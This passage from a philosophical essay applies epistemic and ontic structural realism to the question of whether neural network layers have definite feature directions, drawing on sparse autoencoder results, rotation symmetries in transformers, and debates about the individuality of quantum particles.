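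On Pythia-160M, however, the modified version was no more consistent across training runs than the ordinary one, with an average similarity of 0.80, even though it reconstructed the activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. A structuralist could instead take it as a sign that real activations, unlike the artificial ones, do not come from a single sparse dictionary. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

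### Theorems that use other evidence

Other uniqueness theorems start from the variables that generated the data. In independent component analysis, these are statistically independent sources mixed together, and in causal representation learning, they are causes that someone could manipulate. If the mixing can be nonlinear, the data alone do not determine the sources. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists kinds of additional information that can make up for this, including auxiliary variables and the time order of the observations.

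In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) consider a classifier trained on labels that depend in a particular way on hidden variables. If the layer has enough dimensions and training reaches the best possible solution, the part of the layer's activations that affects the classification is linear in those variables. If the variables are also sparse and the spark condition holds, we can recover each one. With too few dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear and recovery fails. These results give feature realists a reason, independent of the activations, to expect linear features, but they require assumptions about the source of the data and the success of training.

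These results cast doubt on the first premise, since activations over a fixed set of inputs need not be our only evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They describe an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few respects, which provably recovers the properties that vary. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder cannot separate them. We would then not know the individual features, but we might learn them from better pairs. The epistemic view needs the stronger claim that no obtainable evidence would be enough.

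### Do rival lists share a geometry?

The third premise is true of the activations that the rival lists rebuild, but only because we required each list to rebuild the same ones. It can fail for the codes. In the toy case, the inner product of the first two activation vectors is 6, while the inner product of their codes is 6 with the native axes, 8 with the diagonals, and 0 with the dictionary that has one entry per input. To recover 6 from the codes in the last two cases, we also need the angles between the dictionary's entries. A researcher who ran RSA on the codes would therefore find different similarity structures in equally accurate dictionaries.

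The premise also omits that rival dictionaries share many individual directions as well as a geometry. In GPT-2, about half of the entries recur in nearly every run. If what we know is what the dictionaries share, then we know some feature directions.

The argument works best for the unstable entries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these entries rarely recur individually but concentrate in a region of activation space that does recur. The main directions along which the unstable entries spread out in one run also accounted well for those in other runs. This is weaker than agreement on a full table of similarities, and the region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the whole space's. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) formally defines a related kind of partial knowledge, in which the evidence identifies blocks of variables but not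 the individual variables within them.

To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty in almost every run. They found the plane too, but an entry for one of the twenty directions reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The theorem does not guarantee recovery here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition for codes with two or more active features. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way. In the artificial case the twenty directions were real, and a further analysis partly recovered them by grouping examples in which only one unstable entry was active.

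## The ontic view: there is only the structure

The twenty directions in the artificial plane were real because the researchers had put them there, but nobody puts feature directions into a language model. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and the resulting model may or may not contain a list of features that we could be ignorant of. On the ontic view, it contains no features beyond the relations among its activations, or none independent of those relations.

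### Why Ladyman left the epistemic form

The epistemic form deals with discarded entities such as the ether by making no claim to know what they are like. One way to do this is to rewrite a theory as a Ramsey sentence, which replaces each name for an unobservable thing with a phrase of the form "there is something that". The claim that the ether vibrates in a certain way becomes the claim that there is something that vibrates in that way.

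According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new sentence still asserts that the thing exists and picks out exactly the same thing as the original theory. Ladyman therefore argued that the epistemic form helps little with theory change, because it keeps the discarded objects and merely stops describing them. In his view, theories succeed because they represent relations of necessity and possibility among phenomena, which he calls modal structure. Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth survives in current physics, along with its predictions about what would happen in other circumstances, although Einstein's theory has replaced his account of gravity. A network's modal structure would include how it would treat inputs that nobody has run, which no finite table of similarities records.

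Suppose researchers replace one dictionary with a better one. On the epistemic view, both were attempts to describe the same hidden features. Ladyman's reasoning suggests leaving the hidden features out, because the structure that both dictionaries captured already explains why both were useful. This argument is weaker when the dictionaries share many entries, since those entries could also explain why both were useful.

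Esfeld and Lam (2006), in *Moderate structural realism about space-time*, doubt that either form of structural realism solves the problem of theory change. If our theories only ever describe relations, then our views about relations change when our theories do, and the pessimistic induction applies to those views too. They take two other arguments for the ontic view more seriously. The first is that we should not posit properties that, according to our own theory of knowledge, we cannot know. The second is that parsimony favors the ontic view, because we have to accept relations anyway and should add intrinsic properties only if we need them. Applied to features, the parsimony argument assumes that features explain nothing beyond what the relations already explain, which feature realists deny.

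Ladyman also argued from quantum particles, because he thought physics left open whether they are individuals. McKenzie (2017), in *Ontic Structural Realism*, thinks it too hasty to eliminate objects just because our theories don't determine some crucial feature of them, and reports that Ladyman no longer relies on this argument. Likewise, even if no evidence could settle which directions in a neural network are its features, it would not follow that the network has no features.

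### Three claims about feature directions

Ontic structural realism comes in at least three forms, and they make quite different claims about networks.

The eliminative form holds that there are relations but no individual objects. Philosophers usually associate it with *Remodelling structural realism* (French and Ladyman, 2003). Its defenders accept that your laptop is on the table. According to McKenzie, they hold only that we can account for such truths without a category of objects. Applied to a network, the eliminative form implies that no direction in activation space is a feature. On this view, "This direction stands for German" is at best shorthand for facts about how the activation vectors relate to one another, and a full account of the network could leave the direction out.

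Esfeld and Lam defend a moderate form, on which objects exist but all there is to them is the relations in which they stand. They compare this to the idea that a belief gets its content from its inferential links to other beliefs. On the moderate view, a layer does have feature directions d₁ to dₘ, but each has only relational properties, such as its angles with the other feature directions and its inner products with the activation vectors. A direction is the one for German only because it has large inner products with the activation vectors of German texts, small ones with those of other texts, and a certain angle to the direction for Dutch.

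The dependence form also accepts objects but ranks them below relations. Chakravartty (2012), in *Ontological Priority*, who rejects the view, states it exactly: relata are less fundamental than their relations if they depend on those relations for their identity and not vice versa. For a network, this means that the relations among activation vectors settle which directions are the features. More formally, there is a rule F that takes a data matrix X to a set of directions, and for every orthogonal matrix Q,

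F(XQ) = F(X)Q.

Two layers of the same width with the same Gram matrix must then have the same features, up to the rotation or reflection that maps one layer to the other.

Only the eliminative form denies that there are feature directions. The other two are compatible with feature realism, since a network could have a definite set of features that owe their identity to the structure. Esfeld and Lam (2010), in *Ontic structural realism as a metaphysics of objects*, report Steven French's argument that such features would be too thin to count as objects, so both forms collapse into the eliminative one. The argument is less persuasive for networks, because researchers can push activations along a direction whether or not the structure fixes that direction.

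The dependence form has a harder problem, because the dependence seems to run the other way. Esfeld and Lam give the example of mass, where the masses of two objects determine which is heavier. A feature realist can say the same about similarity. In the toy case of the two researchers, the amounts of each feature in the first two inputs determine their inner product, as 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 with the native axes and 2√2 × 2√2 − √2 × √2 = 6 with the diagonals. Either list of features determines the whole table of similarities, but since both lists give the same table, the table alone doesn't determine the features.

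If sparsity or some other constraint lets us work out the features from the table, the features and the table determine each other, which fits the moderate form better than the dependence form. Otherwise, structuralists need a reason to disregard the difference between the two lists, and symmetry can provide one.

### The argument from symmetry

Counting longitude from Paris instead of Greenwich changes the longitude of every city, but not the distance between any two. We conclude that the zero meridian is a convention. The physicist Max Born generalised this idea, writing that what suggests reality is "always some kind of invariance". Applied to networks, the argument would run:

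1. If a symmetry of a system turns one description of it into another, both descriptions are equally correct.
2. Whatever differs between equally correct descriptions is an artefact of description.
3. Rotations of activation space are symmetries of a network.
4. Rotations change the feature directions.
5. So feature directions are artefacts of description.

The premise that rotations are symmetries of a network needs evidence, and the similarity measures cannot provide it. Linear CKA ignores rotations by definition. In the same way, turning all the cities on a globe together about an arbitrary axis leaves the distances between them unchanged, so nobody could locate the poles from a table of those distances. But the Earth does have poles, because it spins, so the rotation is not a symmetry of the planet even though it preserves every distance in the table.

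A rotation of a layer's activations is a symmetry of a network only if changing the weights before and after the layer can produce the rotated activations while keeping the network's design and its output for every input the same. The weights after the layer can undo the rotation, but the layer itself may be unable to produce the rotated activations. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. In the earlier three-input example, rotation gave the first unit a response of −0.71 to the second input, which such a unit could not produce with any weights.

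The residual stream of a transformer is a better candidate. The layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, which can be adjusted to cancel out a rotation of the stream, though the steps that rescale the activations complicate this. Even if the design allows any rotation, training might still favour particular axes, and we can find out whether it does only by experimenting on trained networks.

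The premise that rotations change the feature directions is ambiguous. Rotating activation space changes the coordinates of a feature direction d, just as moving the zero meridian changes London's longitude without moving London. But if d rotates along with the activation vectors, its inner product with each of them stays the same. In the toy case, the diagonal still runs from the second input to the first after any rotation. By Born's standard, this relation between the direction and the activation vectors is as real as the distances are.

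So even if rotations are symmetries of the network, the argument counts only against native axes and directions we specify by coordinates, not against directions that the shape of the cloud picks out. To eliminate those too, a structuralist would have to show that the cloud picks out no direction, as would be true if the activation vectors were spread evenly over a sphere. For most clouds, then, the symmetry argument supports the dependence form better than the eliminative one.

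The invariance test does not give the dependence form a list of features, however, because any direction that is a weighted sum of activation vectors can be described by the coefficients of that sum, which rotation leaves unchanged. In the toy case, the first native axis points along three times the first activation vector minus the second, since 3(3, 1) − (1, 3) = (8, 0). If we rotate the cloud, the same sum gives the correspondingly rotated direction, although this is no longer the axis of a unit. We need a further criterion, such as sparsity or an effect on the network's output, to choose among the many directions that pass the test.

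### Relations without relata

The most common objection to the eliminative form is that relations need things to relate. Chakravartty introduces the problem with Alice's remark about the Cheshire Cat, that she has often seen a cat without a grin but never a grin without a cat. Psillos, in *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?* (2006), likewise argues that structures need objects. Esfeld and Lam point out that the relations in a physical system are concrete, so something in the world has to stand in them, even if a Platonist might accept abstract relations that exist without relata.

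One reply is that whatever looks like an object is, on closer analysis, a further structure, and so on without end. McKenzie considers this coherent but sees no empirical reason to believe it. Eliminativists more often reply that objects are merely the points where relations intersect, which brings their view close to the dependence form. *Radical Ontic Structural Realism and Holistic Monism* defends the more radical versions but argues that they can answer the objection only by adopting a certain kind of holism. Esfeld and Lam, who defend a moderate form, accept that relations need relata and deny only that the relata need intrinsic properties. They add that the objection applies to the dependence form too, because if objects derive from relations, there must be relations without relata for them to derive from.

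With neural networks, an ontic structural realist can more easily avoid positing relations without objects that stand in them. The entries of a similarity table are relations between the activation vectors of inputs, not between feature directions. Someone can therefore deny that feature directions exist and still keep the inputs as the objects that stand in the relations.

The inputs are objects in the ordinary sense. A text has an author and a length whether or not anyone runs it through a network, and its identity does not depend on the similarity structure. Two different texts may produce the same activation vector, and so have identical rows in the table, but they are still two texts. In the toy case, swapping the first two inputs leaves every entry in the table unchanged, so we could not tell from the table alone which was which.

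This makes the eliminative view of features much more modest than French and Ladyman's position. It rejects one kind of object inside a network but accepts texts, images and computers. But the objection returns if we define the structure as relations among features, such as the angles between a dictionary's entries. Someone who thinks only those angles are real still needs the entries as relata, so the moderate form would suit them better.

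Keeping the inputs also leaves room for feature realism. Chakravartty notes that scientific relations often hold between properties rather than objects. The ideal gas law, for example, relates pressure, volume and temperature. A feature realist can say that similarities between inputs likewise rest on relations between properties, namely how much of each feature the inputs have. The eliminativist cannot refute this by showing that the similarity table has relata, and so still needs an argument against features.

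### Telling a network from a table of numbers

Bas van Fraassen objects that if everything is structure, the word "structure" no longer contrasts with anything: "if there is no non-structure, there is no structure either". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the core of this objection is that purely structural terms cannot explain the difference between a mathematical structure and a physical one. The Gram matrix in the toy case also describes three points on a sheet of graph paper, or three pairs of numbers that nobody has written down. If the layer were only structure, nothing would distinguish it from those points or numbers.

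Some structuralists accept a version of this conclusion. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that the world is a mathematical structure. Others, such as Simon Saunders, reply that mathematics describes the world's structure without being identical to it. Ladyman and Don Ross, who developed the ontic view in a 2007 book, say that we cannot give an account of what makes the world's structure physical.

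For a network, we can give such an account. *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism* (Chakravartty 2004) distinguishes abstract structure, which a house shares with its blueprint, from concrete structure, which consists of particular relations between particular kinds of thing. The Gram matrix describes an abstract structure, while the layer has a concrete one, because a computer produces these activations from these inputs and later layers use them to compute an output. The modest view of features keeps the inputs and the computer, so it can contrast the structure with things that are not structure.

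But this answer requires counting causal relations as part of what makes the structure the network's own. Two layers could have the same Gram matrix even if the rest of one network used the activations and the rest of the other ignored them. Psillos argues that the ontic view has no room for causation, because relations alone do not bring anything about. Steven French replies that modal structure can fill causation's role. In a network, this modal structure would have to include how changing the activations would affect the output.

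### Features as real patterns

Chakravartty has also asked eliminativists why certain properties keep occurring together. Negative charge comes with a particular rest mass, for instance, and he asks whether this is a coincidence or an object. A similar question arises if a single direction separates German news, German poems and German recipes from their counterparts in other languages. Steven French answers that objects are nothing more than such coincidences. Ladyman and Ross give a fuller answer using Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern.

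Very roughly, a real pattern is something that allows a simpler description of an underlying set of facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must also figure in regularities that extend to new cases, and contribute something there that nothing else already does. A wave is a real pattern for a surfer, who uses it to predict what the water will do. It has vague edges and lasts only a few seconds, and no list of the ocean's basic constituents would include it. Ladyman and Ross treat being a real pattern as the criterion for existence, so on their view waves exist.

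A dictionary can measurably satisfy the first condition. Suppose a layer has 768 units and we store each activation as a 16-bit number, so that an activation vector takes 12,288 bits. If a dictionary has 16,384 entries and each input uses 64 of them, we can instead store a 14-bit label and a 16-bit coefficient for each entry used, or 1,920 bits in all. The dictionary takes about 200 million bits, so it reduces total storage only after roughly 19,000 activation vectors. This comparison slightly overstates the dictionary's advantage, because the dictionary reconstructs the activations only approximately.

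A real pattern must support predictions as well as compress old data. The entry for German should help us predict something about German texts that were not used to train the dictionary. By both standards, the entries that recur across training runs have a better claim to be real than the unstable ones, since the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions depend on them far more. Philosophers still dispute the exact definition of a real pattern, and one critic argues that compressibility does not capture patterns that are coarser than the underlying facts. This objection matters for features, since a coarse dictionary entry may be useful because it ignores detail.

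On this account, a structuralist can say that a network has a direction for German in the same sense that the sea has waves. Feature realists want more than this, because a network could have many real features without having one definite set of them. A coarse dictionary and a fine one may both compress the activations and support predictions, and so may two dictionaries whose features cut across each other.

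## Whether activations have a nature beyond their structure

Both the epistemic and the ontic view contrast a network's relational structure with an intrinsic nature, which we cannot know on the epistemic view and have no reason to believe in on the ontic view. Electrons may have such a nature, but it is less clear what it could be in a network, where the relations hold between lists of numbers in a computer.

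### The access objection

The idea of an unknowable nature comes from reflecting on physics. An electron's charge makes it repel other electrons and curve in a magnetic field, which are both ways of interacting with other things. Frank Jackson and Rae Langton, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to epistemic structural realism, conclude that we can learn only about causal and relational properties from science and cannot know intrinsic natures. Jackson considers the reply that a thing's nature consists of its relational properties, but thinks this makes it a mystery what stands in the relations.

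Activations seem to have no hidden nature, because the similarity relations hold between activation vectors, which anyone with a copy of the network can read. According to the access objection, this leaves nothing for us to be ignorant of, contrary to the epistemic view.

The objection shows that the activations are not hidden, but someone could know every number in a network without knowing what a given direction represents or what would happen if they pushed the activations along it. To support the epistemic view, a hidden nature would have to be intrinsic, unknown and relevant to someone listing features. The most likely candidates are the unit values, the physical state of the chip, the content of a direction and its causal role in later layers.

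### Unit values

In the toy case of the two researchers, the first input produced the activation vector (3, 1). The first unit's value of 3 is about as intrinsic as a property of an activation can be, since it does not depend on any other input. It is also fully known, though the similarity table omits it. Whether it matters to someone listing features depends on whether it affects what the network computes.

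To find out, we can rotate one layer's activation vector h and compensate in the next layer's weights W, as in Raghu and colleagues' argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps:

(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that this holds exactly in a plain network whose last layer is a linear function of the activations. It can fail if a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each unit separately between the rotation and that layer.

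Suppose the next layer has one unit, with weights 2 and −1, and we rotate the activations by 45 degrees. For the first two inputs, we get:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Weighted sum, weights (2, −1) | 5 | −1 |
| Rotated activations | (1.41, 2.83) | (−1.41, 2.83) |
| Weighted sum, rotated weights (2.12, 0.71) | 5 | −1 |
| The same sum with a ReLU before the reading | 5 | 2 |

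Without the ReLU, rotating the activations and compensating in the weights does not change the network's output. For the second input, a ReLU would leave the original vector (1, 3) unchanged, but it sets the rotated vector's negative entry to zero. In general, no adjustment of the later weights can restore the lost number.

When a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, we can still change the activations in some ways without changing the network's output, provided we adjust the weights to match. The proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) relies on the fact that reordering the units before such a function has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. With a ReLU, we can also multiply any unit's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. But most rotations mix the units, so rotating before the function gives a different result from rotating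 afterwards.

In a transformer, by contrast, each block multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix before applying its nonlinearity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the weights compensate for a rotation of the stream. The input weights undo the rotation before the nonlinearity, and the output weights apply it again to the result before the block adds that result to the stream. Every block therefore receives and passes on a rotated stream, while its internal units hold exactly the values they held before.

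The remaining obstacle is the step that rescales the stream before each block. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a quantity that depends only on its length. Rotation preserves length, and *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's function unchanged. If the model also has a learned multiplier for each unit, we must first absorb the multipliers into the next weights. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the units from each unit. This turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which has length 1.41, but turns the rotated vector (1.41, 2.83) into (−0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. LayerNorm is therefore sensitive to the axes, but only because it singles out the direction in which all units are equal.

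Unit values are therefore not a hidden nature in either setting. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, we know the unit values, but the output does not depend on which axes we use to describe the activations. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds that certain axes still become special in practice, which other researchers attribute to the optimiser used in training. In a layer with a unit-by-unit nonlinearity, unit values matter to the output because of what the nonlinearity does to them, which is a causal fact that researchers also know.

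The same method casts doubt on the similarity table. In the attention part of a transformer, each token receives a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from other tokens, and an output matrix multiplies the result. There is no nonlinearity between the matrix that produces the value vectors and the output matrix. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that we can therefore apply any invertible matrix to the value vectors, including one that stretches them, and cancel its effect in the output matrix. If (3, 1) and (1, 3) were value vectors, doubling the first coordinate would raise their inner product from 6 to 15 without changing the model's output. Anyone who dismisses unit values because the output does not depend on them should dismiss distances between value vectors for the same reason. A structuralist who wants to keep those distances needs a different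 reason, such as that stretching the vectors changes how the model trains.

### The state of the chip

When a network runs, its activations are patterns of charge in a chip's memory. This physical state is a good candidate for something intrinsic, and it is one answer to Jackson's question about what stands in the causal relations. If charge has a further nature that we cannot learn from physics, that nature is unknown in ordinary objects too, so our ignorance of it is not specific to neural networks.

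Engineers often change the physical state without regard to features. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a model's activations and weights so that the model can run on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible values, so a few very large activations would cause all the others to be rounded coarsely. Rotation spreads the large activations over many units. Apart from rounding, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original, even though the chip stores different bits. A list of features would be of little use if it had to change whenever someone compressed the model or moved it to another machine.

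### What a direction represents

Content matters far more to someone listing features, since the entries in the list have labels such as "German". We also cannot determine content from the activations alone. Printing a direction's coordinates does not reveal that it stands for German, just as printing a word in an unfamiliar script does not reveal its meaning. It is harder to say whether content is intrinsic. If the relations inside a network fixed what its parts stand for, content would at least be internal to the network, though still relational.

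Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested whether the relations among a network's output units reveal what each unit represents. The motivation was a claim about consciousness, that a brain state which is an experience of a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle. Lässig trained 1,000 networks with each training method to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig then shuffled each network's output units and computed the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of every pair. The task was to work out from this ten-by-ten table which unit stood for which digit.

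The most successful method averaged the tables of five networks whose units had known labels. It then compared this average with a new network's table under all 3,628,800 orderings of the units and chose the closest match. In ten test networks trained using dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the hidden units at each training step, the method identified every unit correctly. In networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The two kinds of network recognised digits almost equally well, so their accuracy does not explain the difference.

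Further tests suggest that identifying a unit depends on the whole pattern of relations. A separate decoder, a small transformer, did much worse when it was given only a unit's similarities to the others and not the similarities among those others. When Lässig used the matching method on only two output units, it performed at chance, because their single similarity is the same in both directions and cannot distinguish them. Accuracy relative to chance rose with each unit added. The matching also worked well between networks with hidden layers of different sizes.

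These relations, however, are between weights, whereas the similarity table that RSA and CKA use records relations between activations. The method also depends on five networks that were already labelled. Similarly, one could identify ten cities from an unlabelled table of distances by comparing it with a labelled one, but only because somebody knew the names. If another network had learned ten unrelated categories with the same pattern of similarities, the method would misidentify them as digits. Lässig replies that the decoder discovers consistent patterns instead of imposing a convention, and that a broader decoder might infer the context too. In support, another decoder classified dropout networks by whether they had learned digits or clothing, with 99.8% accuracy. That makes an accidental match less likely, but the decoder had still learned the difference from labelled examples.

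Philosophers disagree about whether resemblance of this kind can fix content. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin separates the question of why a state represents anything from that of why it represents one thing and not another. He reads Paul Churchland, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie as answering the second question. On their view, a network's states have their particular contents because the space of those states resembles the space of the things the network classifies, much as the heights of a mercury column are ordered in the same way as temperatures.

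The usual objection is that such resemblances are too easy to find. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses an experiment in which the similarities among language models' activations for colour words partly matched the similarities among the colours. The match might be a coincidence, or the activations might match patterns in how people use the words, which in turn match the colours. In the second case, the model might represent only language. Williams argues that a resemblance can ground representational content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task.

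Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* sets theories of content aside but offers a test for whether a system exploits a resemblance between relations. If weakening the resemblance, with everything else unchanged, makes the system perform worse, this is evidence that the system uses it. Crickets have cells that fire faster when they detect a bat's ultrasound. If these cells fired a hundred times faster instead of fifty, and still did so only when a bat was near, the cricket would escape just as often, so it uses the two states of each cell but not the relation between them. Artiga thinks nobody has yet shown that neural networks pass this test in the way Churchland's account suggests.

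Stretching the value vectors and compensating in the output matrix is an instance of Artiga's test. It can weaken any resemblance between the distances among those vectors and distances in the world without affecting the model's performance, so the model does not exploit those distances. Attention does use other relations. It computes an inner product between vectors derived from two tokens to set how much one draws on the other. Mallory argues that this operation lets a transformer exploit relations that older recurrent networks, which compress a text into a single vector, cannot compute. But attention compares tokens within one text, whereas the tables behind RSA and CKA usually compare separate inputs. The network processes those inputs independently, so no part of it responds to the distances between them.

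If Williams is right, content depends on what the network does with its states and how those states relate to the world, so it is relevant and often unknown, but not intrinsic. Knowing the content also would not settle the two researchers' dispute about vehicles, since they could agree that the layer represents German and still disagree about which direction represents it.

### What a direction does

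A direction's causal role is its effect on later layers. In the example with weights 2 and −1, moving the activations one unit along the first native axis raises the next unit's sum by 2, and moving them one unit along the second lowers it by 1. Moving them one unit along the colleague's diagonals raises it by 2.12 or 0.71, which are the rotated weights in the table. Moving them along (1, 2) has no effect, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

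None of this is intrinsic to the direction, since replacing the later weights would change all of it, and none of it is in the similarity table. It matters to someone listing features, because a feature that affects nothing cannot help explain the model's behaviour. One multiplication reveals the effect in the example, but in a large model the effect of a push passes through many nonlinear steps and varies with the input, so researchers have to run the model to find it, and they cannot run every input. Causal roles are therefore unknown in the same way as the result of a long calculation that nobody has done yet.

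### Where the line falls

The candidates for an activation's nature that come closest to being intrinsic are either known or irrelevant to features, while content and causal role matter but are relational. This roughly fits the view of Stathis Psillos, who argues that a thing's nature and structure "form a continuum" and that we can know one as well as the other. When scientists say what mass is, they list its properties and the laws it obeys. As they learn more of these, they learn more about its nature. Psillos thinks it is unclear what else there could be to capture once the list is complete.

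Votsis replies in the doctoral thesis *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories* (2004) that a continuum has two distinct ends, so the metaphor does not rule out a distinction between nature and structure. If "nature" means all of a thing's properties, then its structure is only some of those properties, and we might know the structure alone. Votsis proposes to use "nature" for whatever a description leaves out when it specifies things only up to isomorphism.

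This definition is clear, but it turns the epistemic view into Russell and Carnap's strict version, which fits networks badly because researchers know which relation they have measured. We would also learn very little from a purely formal description. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that for any given pattern, we can find a relation with that pattern among the members of any large enough collection. We could pair up three spoons to match the pattern of any relation among three inputs. So if we know only that some relation among the inputs has a certain pattern, we know only how many inputs there are.

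Chakravartty agrees with Psillos that we cannot know structure without knowing something of natures, but he still distinguishes the two. He takes structures to be relations between causal properties, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. Mass, for example, disposes a body to accelerate when a force acts on it. The relation between force and acceleration holds only while a force acts, but the body has its mass regardless. We learn something about the property by observing the relation, but the property may also dispose the body to enter relations that nobody has observed.

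Suppose a network's later layers make German words more likely when activations move in a certain direction, but a researcher records activations only for English texts, which don't differ along that direction. The resulting similarity table won't show the direction, but the network is still disposed to respond to it. We could discover this disposition by giving the network German text or by changing the activations directly.

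David Papineau objected to such views, arguing that restricting belief to structure is no restriction if structure includes natures. Chakravartty answers by separating detection properties, which we know through their effects on our instruments, from auxiliary properties, which a theory adds without such support. We find the detection properties by giving the theory's equations the minimal interpretation that makes sense of what we detect. For Fresnel's equations, this interpretation includes the intensity and direction of light but not the ether. Chakravartty concedes that a minimal interpretation is often hard to identify, especially without hindsight.

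We know a network's equations exactly, which makes it easier to tell what a minimal interpretation of its activations must include. Suppose two researchers describe the same activations h using different axes. If the next layer reads them linearly, as hW, the interpretation must include their effect on the weighted sum but not either researcher's axes, which remain auxiliary until further evidence supports one set. If a ReLU acts on the activations first, it acts on each unit separately, so the interpretation must also include the native axes. Showing that each axis represents one property would still require evidence about content.

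The remaining distinction is therefore between the relations observed in a sample of activations and the causal properties that also govern untested cases. On the epistemic view, these causal properties can be what we are ignorant of, but our ignorance is partial and experiments can reduce it. An ontic structuralist loses little by rejecting hidden intrinsic natures, since nobody needs them to list features. The structuralist would have to show that the network's causal properties don't single out any feature directions to reject those as well.

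## Interchangeable neurons and indistinguishable particles

Reordering the units of a ReLU layer, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, although most rotations of the layer do. Similarly, swapping two electrons makes no observable difference. Ladyman drew on this symmetry of quantum particles in an early argument for the ontic view. If the same reasoning worked for networks, it would cast doubt on single units and on any feature direction along a unit's axis.

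### Swapping electrons

Suppose two particles of the same kind can each be in the left or right half of a box. In *Understanding Permutation Symmetry*, French and Rickles count the possible arrangements. Two ordinary balls have four: both on the left, both on the right, ball a on the left with ball b on the right, and the reverse. If all four are equally likely, the chance of finding one ball on each side is 1/2. For bosons, such as photons, the last two arrangements count as one, so there are three equally likely arrangements and the chance is 1/3. The last two also count as one for fermions, such as electrons, but two fermions cannot share a state, so there is always one on each side.

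Many physicists concluded that quantum particles are not individuals. Hermann Weyl wrote that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron", since there is no fact about which of two electrons is in which state. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) describes another way to explain the counts. The joint state of like particles is always symmetric (a swap leaves it unchanged) or antisymmetric (a swap reverses its sign), and never switches between the two. Perhaps the particles are individuals, but the states in which a swap would matter are not available to them.

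If electrons are individuals, something must make each one the electron it is. According to Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles, no two things have all their properties and relations in common. Two classical particles with the same mass and charge obey this principle as long as they can't be in the same place at once. Electrons seem to violate it. The standard example is the singlet state of two electrons,

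(|↑⟩|↓⟩ − |↓⟩|↑⟩) / √2,

where the first arrow in each product gives the spin of electron 1 and the second that of electron 2. Swapping the electrons reverses the sign of the whole expression, which affects no measurement. Their spins are opposite along every direction, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own. They can share a spatial state too, as when both are in the lowest orbit of an atom.

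The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that Steven French and Michael Redhead drew from such cases in 1988. Either quantum particles are not individuals, or each is an individual because of a bare "thisness" (also called a haecceity) that we could not observe. Ladyman hoped to avoid the choice by giving up the objects and keeping the structure.

### Telling things apart by a relation

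Simon Saunders thinks the dilemma overlooks a way in which things can differ. It depends on a distinction of W. V. Quine's, which Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, make precise. Two things are

- absolutely discernible if one has a property that the other lacks,
- relatively discernible if some relation holds between them in one direction only,
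- weakly discernible if some relation holds between them in both directions, but neither has it to itself.

The philosopher Max Black imagined two identical iron spheres, a mile apart in otherwise empty space. They share all their properties, but each is a mile from the other and neither is a mile from itself, so there must be two. Objects are weakly discernible if they stand in an irreflexive relation like this one, which nothing bears to itself. Having opposite spin is also irreflexive, and it holds between two electrons in the singlet state, so they are weakly discernible too. In *Are quantum particles objects?* (2006), Saunders concludes that indistinguishable particles can count as objects, except for elementary bosons such as photons.

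The usual objection is that this is circular. A sphere can be a mile from another sphere only if there are already two of them, so the relation cannot make them two. Structuralists can answer that the relation and the things it relates exist together, with neither prior to the other, which is close to the moderate form of the ontic view.

Dieks and Versteegh (2007), in *Identical Quantum Particles and Weak Discernibility*, object that an irreflexive relation need not connect objects at all. Suppose a bank account holds five euros, and a regulation says that each must go to a different account when the money moves. The euros stand in an irreflexive relation, "transferable only to different accounts", but the account does not contain five individual things. The relation concerns only what would happen if someone moved the money. They propose testing for individual objects by introducing an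 outside reference point. A third sphere at unequal distances from Black's two spheres would let us name each of them. But any outside system has the same quantum relations to every electron in a group, so electrons fail the test.

More recently, Caulton (2018) has questioned whether electrons share all their properties. *Qualitative Individuation in permutation-invariant quantum mechanics* argues that philosophers have mistaken the labels 1 and 2 in the formula for names of particles. If the labels stand for nothing physical, we can pick out particles by their states instead, as physicists do when they contrast an electron in the laboratory with one in a distant galaxy. Caulton shows that fermions are then always absolutely discernible, though some bosons are not even weakly discernible. However, there may be several incompatible ways to divide a joint state into particles, and the formalism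 gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Swapping hidden units

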